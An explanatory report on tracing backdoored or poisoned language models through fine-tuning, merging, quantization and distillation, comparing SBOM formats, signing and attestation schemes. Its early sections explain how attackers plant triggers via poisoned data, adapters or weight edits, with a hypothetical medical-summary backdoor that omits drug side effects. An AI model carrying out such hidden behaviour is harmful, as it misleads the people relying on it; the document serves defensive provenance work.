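# Tracing backdoors and poisoned data through fine-tuned AI models with SBOM-style provenance records

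## Backdoors, fine-tuning chains and the records meant to trace them

A provenance record for an AI model lists the earlier models and datasets its makers started from and the steps they used to turn them into the finished model. Software suppliers already keep a similar record, the software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and their relationships. In security, an SBOM is mainly used to trace flaws. When someone finds a vulnerability in a component, anyone with an SBOM for their own product can check whether the product contains that component.

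It is much less clear whether such records can do the same job for a model with a hidden defect. Many organisations that want a language model adapt an existing pretrained one, called a base model, instead of training their own from scratch. Other people then adapt the changed version again. If an attacker planted bad examples in the training data of a popular base model, and nobody noticed until thousands of organisations had built on it, someone would have to work out which deployed models were affected.

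The list could be long. Hugging Face, the largest site for publishing open models, counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family in August 2026, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Alibaba puts the number at more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face counted only models on its own site, which may explain part of the gap, but the size of the family is still uncertain by a factor of two. Hugging Face estimated that roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026, as quoted by Constellation Research.

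### How one model becomes another

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does with an input. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's outputs come close to the examples in the training data.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. It changes the model's weights from W to W + ΔW, where ΔW is the total change. ΔW is usually small relative to W, so a fine-tuned model keeps most of what its parent had learned, which is why people fine-tune.

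An adapter gets a similar result without changing the stored values of W, a large matrix in the base model. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains two thin matrices, P and Q, and adds their product to W, giving W + PQ. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds nearly 17 million numbers, while P and Q with a width of 8 hold about 65,000 between them. Adapters are therefore small files, and people share them separately from the model they fit.

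Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, list several other ways to make a child model from a parent. Three of them matter most for tracing:

- Merging combines the weights of several models into one without further training. The simplest recipe is an average, such as half of each weight from one model and half from the other.
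- Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision. With 4 bits per weight, each number has to snap to one of sixteen levels. A model with 7 billion weights shrinks from about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits to about 3.5, and it also runs faster on modest hardware.
- Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn the teacher's habits without receiving a single one of its weights.

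A descendant is any model made from another through one or more of these steps. A lineage graph shows each model and dataset as a point, and each step as an arrow labelled with the kind of step.

### Backdoors, triggers and poisoned data

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears when a chosen condition, the trigger, is met. For example, a backdoored model might leave out side effects when a patient note mentions a particular drug's brand name, but summarise every other note as well as a clean model would.

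The trigger can be a topic as well as an odd string of characters. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, trace how researchers moved from single tokens (words or fragments of words) to long text templates, topics, cues that cross from one language to another, and vectors that are fed directly into the model and correspond to no text. They suggest thinking of a trigger as a class of conditional patterns. This makes triggers harder to find, since a list of suspicious words will not include a trigger such as "any question about this topic".

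Poisoned data is training data that someone has altered or planted to make a model learn unwanted behaviour. To plant the backdoor in the drug example, an attacker would write a batch of notes that mention the brand name, pair each with a summary that omits the side effects, and mix them into a much larger set of honest examples. Training pushes the model to fit both sets, and the simplest way to do that is to learn to omit side effects only when the brand name appears. Poisoned data can also do harm without a trigger, for instance by making a model more willing to answer dangerous requests in general.

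Besides data poisoning, Li and colleagues describe attackers who edit the weights directly, publish a backdoored adapter for others to download, or upload bad examples through a company's paid fine-tuning service. They say one of the attackers' aims is to make the behaviour survive later fine-tuning, merging and attempts at repair.

Testers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears. If a tester tries 1,000 inputs containing the trigger and the model misbehaves on 930, the rate is 93%. Rates this high are not unusual. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports more than 90% for backdoors that attackers planted with very little injected text during instruction tuning, the kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), an unrelated fine-tune weakened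 a backdoor without removing it, which left an intermediate rate.

This measure requires the tester to know the trigger. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves know it, but a hospital that downloaded a model does not, and it would learn very little from a rate of zero on the wrong trigger. Ordinary accuracy tests do not help either, because a well-made backdoor does not change accuracy on normal inputs.

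Learned behaviour also differs from malware hidden in a model file. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of about 3.3 million public repositories that found five malicious models. The main campaign hid a Windows trojan at the end of the model files. Scanners can look for extra code like this, and safer file formats can block some of it, but neither protects against a backdoor that consists of valid weights.

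### Following a flaw through ordinary software

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies describe an SBOM as a nested "list of ingredients" in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The list should give each component's name, version, producer and identifier, and record dependencies (which components include which others). The agencies also want the list to be complete enough that, when a new flaw is found in a component it does not include, the recipient can conclude that the flaw does not affect them.

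The standard case is Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to log their activity. In late 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered that anyone who could get crafted text into a log message could make the machine fetch and run code of the attacker's choosing. The flaw became public on 9 December, and a fix followed the next day. The hard part was finding the library, because programmers had built it into thousands of other packages, which other programmers had built into their own products, often without knowing it was there. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), noted that no comprehensive "customer list" existed. One federal department told the Board it had spent 33,000 hours on its response.

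Good dependency data allowed a team at Google (2021) to count the packages affected by the Log4j flaw within a week of its disclosure. The team surveyed Maven Central, the main public repository of Java packages, where each package declares the others it needs. They found 35,863 packages that depended on the affected code, more than 8% of the repository. Only about 7,000 depended on it directly. The rest, more than four fifths, depended on it through other packages, and for some the flaw lay nine levels down. The count later fell to just over 17,000, after the official notice was corrected to show that only one of the two Log4j packages it had listed was at fault. Even with excellent dependency data, the count could be accurate only if the faulty component was correctly identified.

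Google's survey used declared dependencies, not SBOMs that companies had received from suppliers. Accounts differ on how much those SBOMs helped. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke with groups representing organisations that used SBOMs, and none reported having used them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. Three years later, CISA's *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Cybersecurity* (2025) said that organisations with SBOMs had reported "a relatively straightforward and efficient response". The Board's account deserves more weight because it comes from interviews held within months of the event, while the CISA guidance makes a case for adoption and does not name the organisations. Log4j is therefore good evidence for following declared dependencies, but weaker evidence for the SBOMs that suppliers were providing in 2021.

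Two further tools make such records harder to fake or confuse. One is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. Two people who compute the same hash can be confident that they hold the same file. But hashes don't show whether two models are related. A model and its quantized copy have unrelated hashes, even if they behave almost identically.

An attestation is a signed statement that a named party or machine carried out a given step on certain inputs and got a certain output. Hashes identify those inputs and that output. The signature lets a reader check who signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since, though the signer may still have been wrong or lying.

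### Four questions inside "tracing"

People who talk about tracing a backdoor may want any of four different things, and the evidence for one is often useless for another.

- **Descent:** which models come from this one?
- **Presence:** is the bad behaviour still there in a given descendant?
- **Cause:** which dataset or step put it in?
- **Repair:** what removes it?

For Log4j, a component list nearly settled all four. The dependency graph showed descent. Presence could largely be determined by looking up which version of the library a product contained, though a product could contain the vulnerable code without ever running it. The project's public history records the cause, a faulty feature that the team accepted from an outside contributor in July 2013. Repair meant installing a corrected version or, in an emergency, deleting `JndiLookup.class`, the small file that held the vulnerable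 code.

All this relies on assumptions that software engineers rarely need to state. One is that the component stays a separate, recognisable part of the product. Another is that the flaw is in that component and travels with it. A third is that someone can replace the component with a better one without rebuilding everything around it. The last is that the list is complete, so a component that isn't on it isn't in the product.

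SBOMs are unreliable in some respects even for ordinary software. In *Poking Around in the Dark*, Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) found that official bodies disagree on what a component is. An online service that a program calls would count under the US government's definition but not under that of Germany's federal security office. The five leading SBOM generators they tested did well on components that a package manager had installed, but missed almost everything that enters a program while it is being built or run.

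Each assumption needs to be tested afresh for models. Completeness is an obvious worry because Hugging Face relies largely on what uploaders choose to type in, whereas Java's build tools read a package's declared dependencies and fetch them. Ajibode and colleagues examined 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that more than half of the entries for how a model was derived from its parent were empty. The other assumptions concern what training does to weights, and better records would not make them true.

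### A poisoned family

A small imaginary family of models shows where the four questions come apart.

| Model | How it came about |
|---|---|
| A | A base model, poisoned before its release |
| B | A after instruction tuning |
| C | A hospital's fine-tune of B |
| D | A 4-bit version of C, made by a third party |
| M | A merge of C with an unrelated fine-tune of A |
| S | A student trained on text written by B |

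None of this is unusual, including D. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune builds, is the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, according to a ranking quoted by Constellation Research.

With honest and complete records, an investigator who starts at A can trace its descendants by following the arrows to B, C, D and M. M descends from A through both C and its other parent, so clearing C would not clear M. S is harder to trace because its maker may have started from another company's base model and used B only to write training text. In that case, A would not appear in a record that lists only the models whose weights went into S.

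Each model on the list needs its own test for the backdoor. The hospital's fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor in C or left it intact, and the rounding that produced D may have changed it again. The lineage graph identifies which models to test, but it doesn't show whether the backdoor is still present in them.

The cause is easy to identify in this example only because A is already known to be poisoned. In practice, the hospital might be the first to notice a problem, when C starts leaving side effects out of its summaries. The fault could lie in A's original data, in the examples that B's developer used for instruction tuning, or in the hospital's own records, and C's behaviour alone may not show which.

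The comparison with Log4j is weakest when it comes to repair. If A's developer ever releases a corrected version, it cannot be swapped into C the way a corrected library can be swapped into a program. B's developer would have to repeat the instruction tuning on the new A, the hospital would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new B, and only then could the third party make a new D. The alternative is to try to remove the behaviour from C directly, without a clean copy of C to compare it with.

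## What an AI bill of materials can say about a model's ancestors

An investigator has a better chance of using an AI SBOM to trace a model's descent than to answer the other three questions. An investigator who knows that A is poisoned needs every later model to have a record that lists its parents in a form a program can search. Governments have published two sets of guidance on what such records should contain. The two main file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have fields for a parent model, but neither has a name for every way of making one model from another.

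### Why the general SBOM rules leave parents out

The minimum elements that CISA and its partners published in July 2026 apply to all software, including AI, but add no elements specifically for AI. They define a dependency as a relationship "where one component is necessary for the operation of the other". The hospital needed B to make C, but C would still run if the hospital deleted its copy of B. By this definition, neither A nor B is a dependency of C.

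The document also lets an SBOM's author leave out non-code files, which the author could easily take to include weights and datasets. This is a problem because the coverage rule lets recipients ignore flaws in unlisted components. The hospital could write a compliant SBOM that lists C and the libraries that run it, but not A. A recipient who learned of a flaw in A and applied the coverage rule would then wrongly conclude that C was safe.

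CISA's partial remedy for ordinary code lets an SBOM's author list working code pasted from another project as if it were a local fork (a separately maintained copy), so that it appears as an included component. This doesn't carry over well to weights, because no part of C's file is a copy of A.

Another general rule is that the author should state whether any missing required information is unknown or deliberately withheld. If people applied this rule to parent models, an investigator could distinguish between a model trained from scratch and one whose origins nobody recorded.

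### The G7 minimum elements for AI

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which adds to the general rules. The cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. The document groups its elements into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Who wrote the SBOM, when and with what tool; dependency relationships |
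| System-level properties | The models, databases and other software in the system, and how data flows between them |
| Models | Name, identifier, version, producer, hash, training methods, and a description that includes lineage |
| Datasets | Identifier, hash, provenance, sensitivity, and derivation from other datasets |
| Infrastructure | The software and hardware that run the system |
| Security properties | Safeguards, certifications, and links to known vulnerabilities |
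| Key performance indicators | Security test results and operating figures |

The dependency relationship is wider here than in the general rules, covering both a component that includes another and one that is "largely derived from" another. The stated purpose is to document forked software and backported software (old versions that have received newer fixes). But a model is a software component under other parts of the guidance, so a developer could reasonably use the relationship to link C to B. The word "largely" is a poor fit for tracing because it has no threshold and may exclude a merge that takes a tenth of its weights from a poisoned model.

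The guidance puts lineage itself in the model description, next to the model's capabilities and known limitations. It rightly gives as examples the predecessor that someone fine-tuned, models used for distillation, and known derivatives. But a description can be plain prose, so one developer might record a searchable link to B's exact version while another writes "fine-tuned from a popular chat model", and both could say they had followed the guidance.

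The elements describe datasets in more detail. Besides a hash of the dataset file, they cover where the data came from, how people collected, cleaned and labelled it, and whether it is largely derived from another dataset. For synthetic data, they include the method that produced it. However, no separate element records which dataset trained which model, and a system may contain several models.

The vulnerability element links to a database of known vulnerabilities in the model or system, though it may be only a static link to the provider's own security page. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that the elements are voluntary and that an SBOM for AI is "not sufficient" by itself. Organisations also have to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

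### Parents and datasets in SPDX

The G7 guidance leaves implementation to others, who mostly use SPDX and CycloneDX, the two formats that CISA describes as widely used.

SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is a Linux Foundation project whose specification covers AI models and datasets in version 3.0.1, released in December 2024 (SPDX, 2024). According to the SPDX AI Working Group, the AI profile describes a model's architecture, training and test results, and the Dataset profile describes the sources, processing and licensing of data.

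An SPDX file is a graph. Each model, dataset, file or person is an element, and typed relationships join them. The full list of 59 types is in SPDX's *RelationshipType*, and these matter most for descent:

- `descendantOf` and `ancestorOf` link a model to its parents or children.
- `hasVariant` links an element to another version of it.
- `trainedOn` and `testedOn` link a model to datasets.
- `generates` links an element to something it produced.
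- `hasInput` and `hasOutput` link a build, meaning one recorded run of a process, to what went in and what came out.

None of the 59 relationship types means "fine-tuned from", "merged from", "quantized from" or "distilled from". The hospital can declare that C is a descendant of B, or record the fine-tuning as a build with B and the patient notes as inputs and C as the output. Either way, a program can't tell from the relationship types which kind of step produced C.

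SPDX 3.1 may bring a finer vocabulary. Bennet (2026) reports in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* that the release candidate has 76 relationship types and updated AI and Dataset profiles. SPDX (2026) published the candidate for testing in January and warned that features could change or disappear before the final release. The project had announced no final version on its *News & Announcements* (2026) page by mid-October.

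A more immediate weakness is that SPDX doesn't require a link to the parent model. According to SPDX's *AI* page, the AI profile requires only two relationships for a model, both about its licence, so a record can conform without listing a parent or any training data.

Parent links can also get lost when records are converted between formats. Hugging Face's model cards (the description pages that uploaders write) have a `finetuned_from` entry. In a field-by-field comparison, ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* matches this entry to SPDX's `informationAboutTraining`, which is free text. A converter built on that mapping would store the parent link as free text, even though SPDX already has `descendantOf` for recording such links.

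### Parents and datasets in CycloneDX

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that works on software security. In December 2025, version 1.7 became an international standard, Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025).

A CycloneDX record for a model, or ML-BOM, treats the model as a component. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, recommends identifying the model by a package URL, a standard address that can end in a commit hash. The hash identifies one exact state of the model's repository, whereas a name such as Qwen-7B could refer to different files after an update. The guide also gives quantized files their own identities, so each of the several quantized versions of a model in one Qwen repository can be a separate component.

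CycloneDX records a model's parents in a part of the record called the pedigree, which has three lists: `ancestors` (what the component is derived from), `descendants` (what others have derived from it) and `variants` (alternative versions). The pedigree can also hold free-text notes, according to mix_sbom's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*, the documentation of a tool that implements the format. Datasets go in the model card, a recommended but optional section of a model's record.

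A sample in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* shows a text-to-speech model whose `ancestors` list contains its base model, with links to the base model's own bill of materials. This pattern suits long chains because each maker needs to know only the previous step. But the sample identifies the ancestor by name and version, without a hash.

CycloneDX names the step better than SPDX does. The *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* defines a property called `tune_method`, with suggested values such as `full`, `sft` (supervised fine-tuning), `rlhf`, `adapter` and `lora`. A second property gives the numerical precision of the weights. Neither the property names nor the suggested values cover merging or distillation. The taxonomy also spells the first property two ways, `tune_method` in the definition and `tuning_method` in the example, so software that searches for only one spelling would miss records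 that use the other.

| Step | SPDX 3.0.1 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a dataset | `trainedOn` | Dataset in the model card |
| Full fine-tuning | Generic descent only | `ancestors`, with a named method |
| Adapter | Generic descent or dependency | `ancestors`, with a named method |
| Quantization | Generic descent or variant | `ancestors` or `variants`, with the precision |
| Merging | Generic descent from each parent | Several `ancestors`, no name for the step |
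| Distillation | No name; can go through a dataset | No name |

Even when CycloneDX has a name for the step that produced a model, it records the name on the model rather than on the link between parent and child. If a model has two ancestors and the method `sft`, a program can't tell which ancestor was fine-tuned.

### TAIBOM's dependency model

Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, propose a stricter structure, the Trusted AI Bill of Materials. It has a distinct kind of object for each part of the process, and fixed links between them:

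1. `TrainingData` objects describe individual datasets, and a `DataPack` groups the ones that a training run used.
2. A `TrainedSystem` combines the `DataPack` with `TrainingCode`, the training software, and produces `Weights`.
3. The `Weights` link to a `Config`, which holds the system's main settings and points to the training data.
4. An `InferenceSystem`, the system that people actually use, combines the `Config` with the code that runs the model.

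The makers hash and sign each object so that a reader can follow the links from the deployed system back to its data. If two `TrainingData` objects have the same hash, two models learned from the same dataset. Matching hashes would help someone find every model trained on a poisoned file.

Safronov and colleagues somewhat overstate TAIBOM's advantage over existing formats. SPDX 3.0.1 can record whether a dataset was used for training or testing, with `trainedOn` and `testedOn`, although they write that SPDX has no way to record a dataset's role. TAIBOM's main advance is making hashed and signed links the norm.

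TAIBOM's published data model has no explicit link from one set of weights to an earlier set, which is a surprising gap for recording a chain of fine-tunes. For C, the `DataPack` would hold the hospital's notes and the `Weights` would be C, leaving no obvious place for B. TAIBOM does treat weights as a kind of data, so the hospital could perhaps enter B's weights as if they were training data, but other people's software would have to know about that convention. The designers also leave for future work what should happen to the signed chain when someone discovers a poisoned dataset in it.

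Other proposals extend an existing format instead. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) adds fields to CycloneDX 1.5 for a hash of the model file and for the source of its training data. It lists no field for a parent model.

### A record for model C

Using CycloneDX, the hospital could describe C like this, with the hashes shortened and everything irrelevant to descent left out:

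```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "hospital/model-C",
  "version": "1.0",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c41e..." }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "developer/model-B",
      "version": "2.1",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b7d0..." }],
      "externalReferences": [
        { "type": "bom", "url": "model-B.cdx.json" }
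      ]
    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [{ "ref": "patient-notes-2026" }]
    },
    "properties": [{
      "name": "cdx:ai-ml:model:parameter:tune_method",
      "value": "sft"
    }]
  }
}
```

A doesn't appear anywhere in C's record. The hospital started from B and may never have heard of A. To trace C back to A, someone has to open B's record and find A listed there.

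### Working the descent query

The investigator has the opposite problem, because the search starts at A and has to move forward. A's own record is little help. Its developer wrote it before any descendants existed, and would have to keep adding strangers' models to the `descendants` list for it to stay current. The practical method is to collect everyone's records and read the parent links backwards:

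1. Start a list of affected models that contains only A.
2. Search all the records for models that have anything on the list as a parent, and add them.
3. Repeat until a search adds nothing new.

One of M's parents, the unrelated fine-tune of A, had no letter in the original table and is called N here. The first search finds B and N, which both list A. The second finds C through B, and M through N. If the records cover teachers as well as parents, it also finds S through B. The third finds D through C, and reaches M again through its other parent. A fourth search finds nothing, so the query ends with six descendants: B, C, D, M, N and S.

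If a scanner could detect A directly inside C, it wouldn't need the records to find it. Scanners can often do this with ordinary software. They unpack a product, hash each file, and compare the hashes with those of known vulnerable libraries. This works because copying a library into a product doesn't alter it.

It fails for C. Suppose one weight in A is 0.4127 and instruction tuning moves it to 0.4131. That change alone gives B's file a different hash. In practice, instruction tuning changes a great many weights, and the hospital's fine-tuning then changes them again. C's file no longer contains A's file, so no part of it will produce A's hash. Hashing each matrix of weights separately would help only if both rounds of tuning left some of the same matrices unchanged, and the G7 guidance doesn't call for that much detail.

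The answer therefore depends entirely on the links that people have declared. Hashes are still useful because they make those links precise. The hash `b7d0...` in C's record links C to one particular version of B, even if someone uploaded the same file under another name.

### An adapter, a merge and a student

A base model is most like a software component when its fine-tuned version is released as a LoRA adapter. If the hospital had released C this way, C would need B loaded to run, so B would count as a dependency even under the general SBOM rules. B's file would also sit unchanged in the deployed system, where a scanner could find its hash.

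But this advantage goes only one step back. A's hash is still missing because B was an ordinary fine-tune, so the investigator still needs B's record to get from A to B. B's hash is also lost if someone merges the adapter into B's weights and saves the result as a single file. The query also has to treat an adapter's dependency on its base model as descent, while ignoring dependencies on ordinary libraries.

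M's record needs to list two parents, and both formats allow this. CycloneDX's `ancestors` is a list, and an SPDX relationship can run from one element to several others. But a list of two ancestors doesn't show whether they are the two models that were merged or a parent and a grandparent. Neither format has a standard field for the merge proportions, which could affect how much of a backdoor carries over to M.

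Leaving out one parent may be harmless or serious, depending on where the poison entered. Suppose M's maker lists N but forgets C. A query that starts at A still finds M, because N also comes from A. But if the bad examples were in B's instruction-tuning data, the query has to start at B, and it would miss M because the only route from B to M runs through C.

S is the hardest case because the natural entry under `ancestors` is the other company's base model, not B. The G7 guidance allows B to be recorded in the lineage description and in the provenance of the synthetic dataset, but either entry could be written as prose.

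SPDX can express the link in a searchable form if the text has its own element in the graph. B `generates` the dataset, and S is `trainedOn` the dataset. In CycloneDX, S's maker could list B as an ancestor of either the dataset or S itself. A query that follows only model-to-model links would miss S in the SPDX version, and also in CycloneDX if B is listed only as the dataset's ancestor. The query therefore has to follow links through datasets too, particularly because text generated by a teacher model can carry signals that no human reader would notice.

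### When the query finds everything

The query is certain to return every descendant of A only under these conditions:

- Every step has a record that lists all of its inputs, including second parents, teachers and quantized originals.
- Each record identifies its parents exactly enough to match them to the right files. If someone converts A to another file format, the conversion needs a record too, because the new file has a new hash.
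- The investigator can read all the records, including those for models that never leave a company or a hospital.
- The query follows every relevant kind of link. If D's maker recorded it as a variant of C, a search of `ancestors` alone will miss it.
- The records are true. Signatures help with this only in part.

If any of these fails, the number of descendants missed depends on where the failure occurs. If D's record is missing, the investigator misses only D. If B's record omits A, the query misses B, C, D and S, four of the six descendants, and finds only N and M.

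For the same reason, the query is more likely to miss a model at the end of a long chain. If each link has a 90% chance of being recorded, independently of the others, the query finds D, three links from A, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. It finds M with a probability of about 95%, because it can reach M by two separate routes. Real omissions are unlikely to be independent, since a publisher who leaves out one parent will probably leave out others.

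## What signatures and attestations prove about a training step

The hospital's record for C names B as C's parent, but the hospital could have entered the wrong version of B by mistake or left out a dataset it would rather not mention. Someone else could also change the record later. A signature makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't show that the original entries were correct. That requires someone to vouch for the training step itself, preferably someone other than the hospital.

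### From a folder of files to a signed statement

A model release is usually a folder. It holds the weights, often split across several files, along with a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Signing the folder takes four steps:

1. A tool hashes every file and collects the hashes in a list called a manifest.
2. The tool puts the hashes into a statement in the format of in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain.
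3. The signer signs the statement with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
4. The signer enters the signature in a public log.

The *Statement layer specification* from in-toto defines the statement's three main parts. The subject lists the files the statement is about, each with its hash. The predicate type names the kind of claim, such as build provenance, and the predicate holds the claim itself. Software matches statements to files by hash alone, so a statement about C still applies if someone renames the file, but not if someone changes a single weight.

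Sigstore, a free signing service, is a common way to do the last two steps. The signer logs in with an existing account and gets a key that is valid for only a few minutes. Without Sigstore, signers typically have to guard a private key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign anything in their name. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log that people can add to but not edit. Each new entry changes a hash computed over the whole log, so nobody can remove or backdate an entry without leaving a mismatch. Signers can also watch the log for signatures others have made in their name.

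The verifier has to know whose signature to expect. The example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* check a model against a claimed identity and the login provider that confirmed it. Without that check, a tampered copy of B would pass verification if a stranger had validly signed it.

Even a signature from the right person doesn't show that the signed statement includes every relevant fact, as Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence*.

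### What SLSA records about a build

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering. Its build provenance is a type of in-toto predicate that describes how a build platform turned source code and other inputs into a finished program. Training has a similar shape, and Maruseac (2024), a Google engineer, presented the two as the same process under different names, with "training" for "build" and "model" for "artifact". The hospital's fine-tuning run would fit the format like this:

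| SLSA field | Software build | Fine-tuning of C |
|---|---|---|
| `builder` | Platform that ran the build | The hospital's training cluster |
| `buildType` | Template for the process | The supervised fine-tuning procedure |
| `externalParameters` | Settings the user chose | Number of passes over the data, learning rate |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Source code and libraries | B (`b7d0...`), the patient notes, the training code |
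| `byproducts` | Logs | Training logs |
| `subject` | Finished program | C (`c41e...`) |

SLSA is better suited to tracing than the general SBOM rules in one respect, because it counts as a dependency anything the process fetches, even if the finished product doesn't need it to run. B is therefore a dependency of C under SLSA but not under CISA's definition.

But SLSA requires only "best effort" completeness in the list of dependencies, even at its highest current build level. A training script could download B partway through a run without the platform detecting it. The provenance would then omit B, C's parent, and still conform to SLSA.

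SLSA also treats the builder as trusted. Verifiers have to check the settings that a user supplied, but they accept the platform's account of the run without checking it. If the hospital runs its own cluster, the builder and the model's maker are the same organisation. The signed provenance is then the hospital's account of its own work, which nobody can later alter without invalidating the signature.

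*SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept, generated such records for models on two commercial build services. Its documentation mentions a use close to tracing, in which users can look up whether their model needs retraining after someone finds a flaw in a training framework. Generating these records is harder for large models. Google Cloud lists the length and cost of training runs as obstacles to adapting SLSA, and notes that tools for storing and changing datasets are less mature than those for code.

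### Signing published models

The Open Source Security Foundation's OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification applies the signing steps to an entire release. The signature goes in a separate file and covers a list of all the model's files with their hashes (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). Signers can use Sigstore, company certificates or a bare key.

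*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, argues for a single signature covering all of a model's files. If a publisher signs each file separately, users have to fetch and check many signatures, and files from different versions can be mixed without detection. For example, every signature would still pass if someone combined this month's weights with last year's configuration.

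OMS does not yet record lineage. In June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues described training-data sources as a future addition, and in September CoSAI still listed signed provenance as a planned feature. An OMS signature on C would identify C's files and the hospital, but not B.

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also counts Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, among the hubs that have integrated OMS. NVIDIA illustrates its "signed" badge with a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Users who check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate learn that the copy is the one NVIDIA published, but nothing about how Meta trained it.

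NVIDIA signs models just before publication. CoSAI warns that with this timing, an insider could alter a model between training and signing, and the signature would then protect the altered version. It recommends signing as early as possible, ideally at the end of training, and again at publication.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found in *Sentry* that hashing a model with 1.6 billion weights took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Hashing a 100-gigabyte model can take several minutes, according to Spoczynski and Melara (2025) in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. These delays are tolerable for a single download, but less so for a company that wants to check every model each time it loads. Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing onto the graphics processor (GPU) and made model authentication up to 269 times faster.

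Their system can also hash each layer of a model separately, which would identify any layers that a fine-tune had left unchanged.

### AIBoMGen: a platform that observes the run

One way to avoid relying on the hospital's word is to have someone else run the training. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a prototype platform at Ghent University that trains models for its users and signs a record of each run. It handles a job as follows:

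1. The user submits a starting model, a dataset and settings through a restricted interface. Users can't run code of their own on the training machines.
2. A worker machine downloads the inputs and trains the model inside an isolated container.
3. The worker notes the software environment and hashes the inputs, the finished model, the metrics and the logs.
4. It puts the hashes into a signed in-toto record, then generates and signs an AI SBOM in CycloneDX format.
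5. The platform stores the results. Anyone can ask it to check the signatures, or to compare a file with the recorded hash.

The threat model assumes that the platform can be trusted but the model's maker may be dishonest. A user might upload a malicious model file, tamper with the run, or swap the finished model for another. The platform counters these attacks with isolated containers, a fixed workflow and signed hashes. Vandendriessche and colleagues exclude unknown flaws in the platform from the threat model, and they acknowledge that anyone who escaped the container or stole the signing key could undermine the records.

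Generating a record took little time compared with training. It took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, about 3% of the shortest training job (13 seconds) and less than 0.2% of the longest (231 seconds). These were small models on one machine with a consumer graphics card, however. Record generation time didn't depend on how long training lasted, but hashing takes longer for bigger files, so a record for a 100-gigabyte model would take minutes.

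The restrictions are the bigger drawback. The prototype supports only TensorFlow classification and regression jobs on tables and images, so the hospital couldn't use it to make C. It signs everything with a single key. It also can't automatically link one model's record to the next, which Vandendriessche and colleagues leave for future work. They say the platform will accept a poisoned dataset in a valid format, because it doesn't judge the quality of data or the intent behind it.

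### Atlas: trusted hardware and a public log

Many organisations rent their training machines, and the company that owns the machines might itself be compromised. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a framework from Intel Labs, is therefore designed not to rely on trust in the companies that run the training, the sites that host models, or the people who make the models. Its design assumes that the users, the verifiers, the log operators, and the hardware can be trusted.

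The hardware is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps a program's memory isolated from the machine's owner. It can also produce signed evidence of which software is running inside it. The prototype uses Intel's version, TDX. For each training step:

1. A small program called the attestation client hashes every input and asks a verification service to check it.
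2. The training code runs inside the protected environment while the client records what happens.
3. The client signs a record of the inputs, the process and the output with a key generated by the hardware.
4. It includes in that record the hash of the signed record for each input.
5. It submits the result to a public log based on Sigstore's.

Including the earlier record's hash links the steps more tightly than matching file hashes alone. If C's record contained only the hash of B's file, someone could later sign a different account of how B was made, and both accounts would fit the file. Including the hash of B's record in C's shows which account the hospital's system had checked.

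In preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning the language model BERT, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half.

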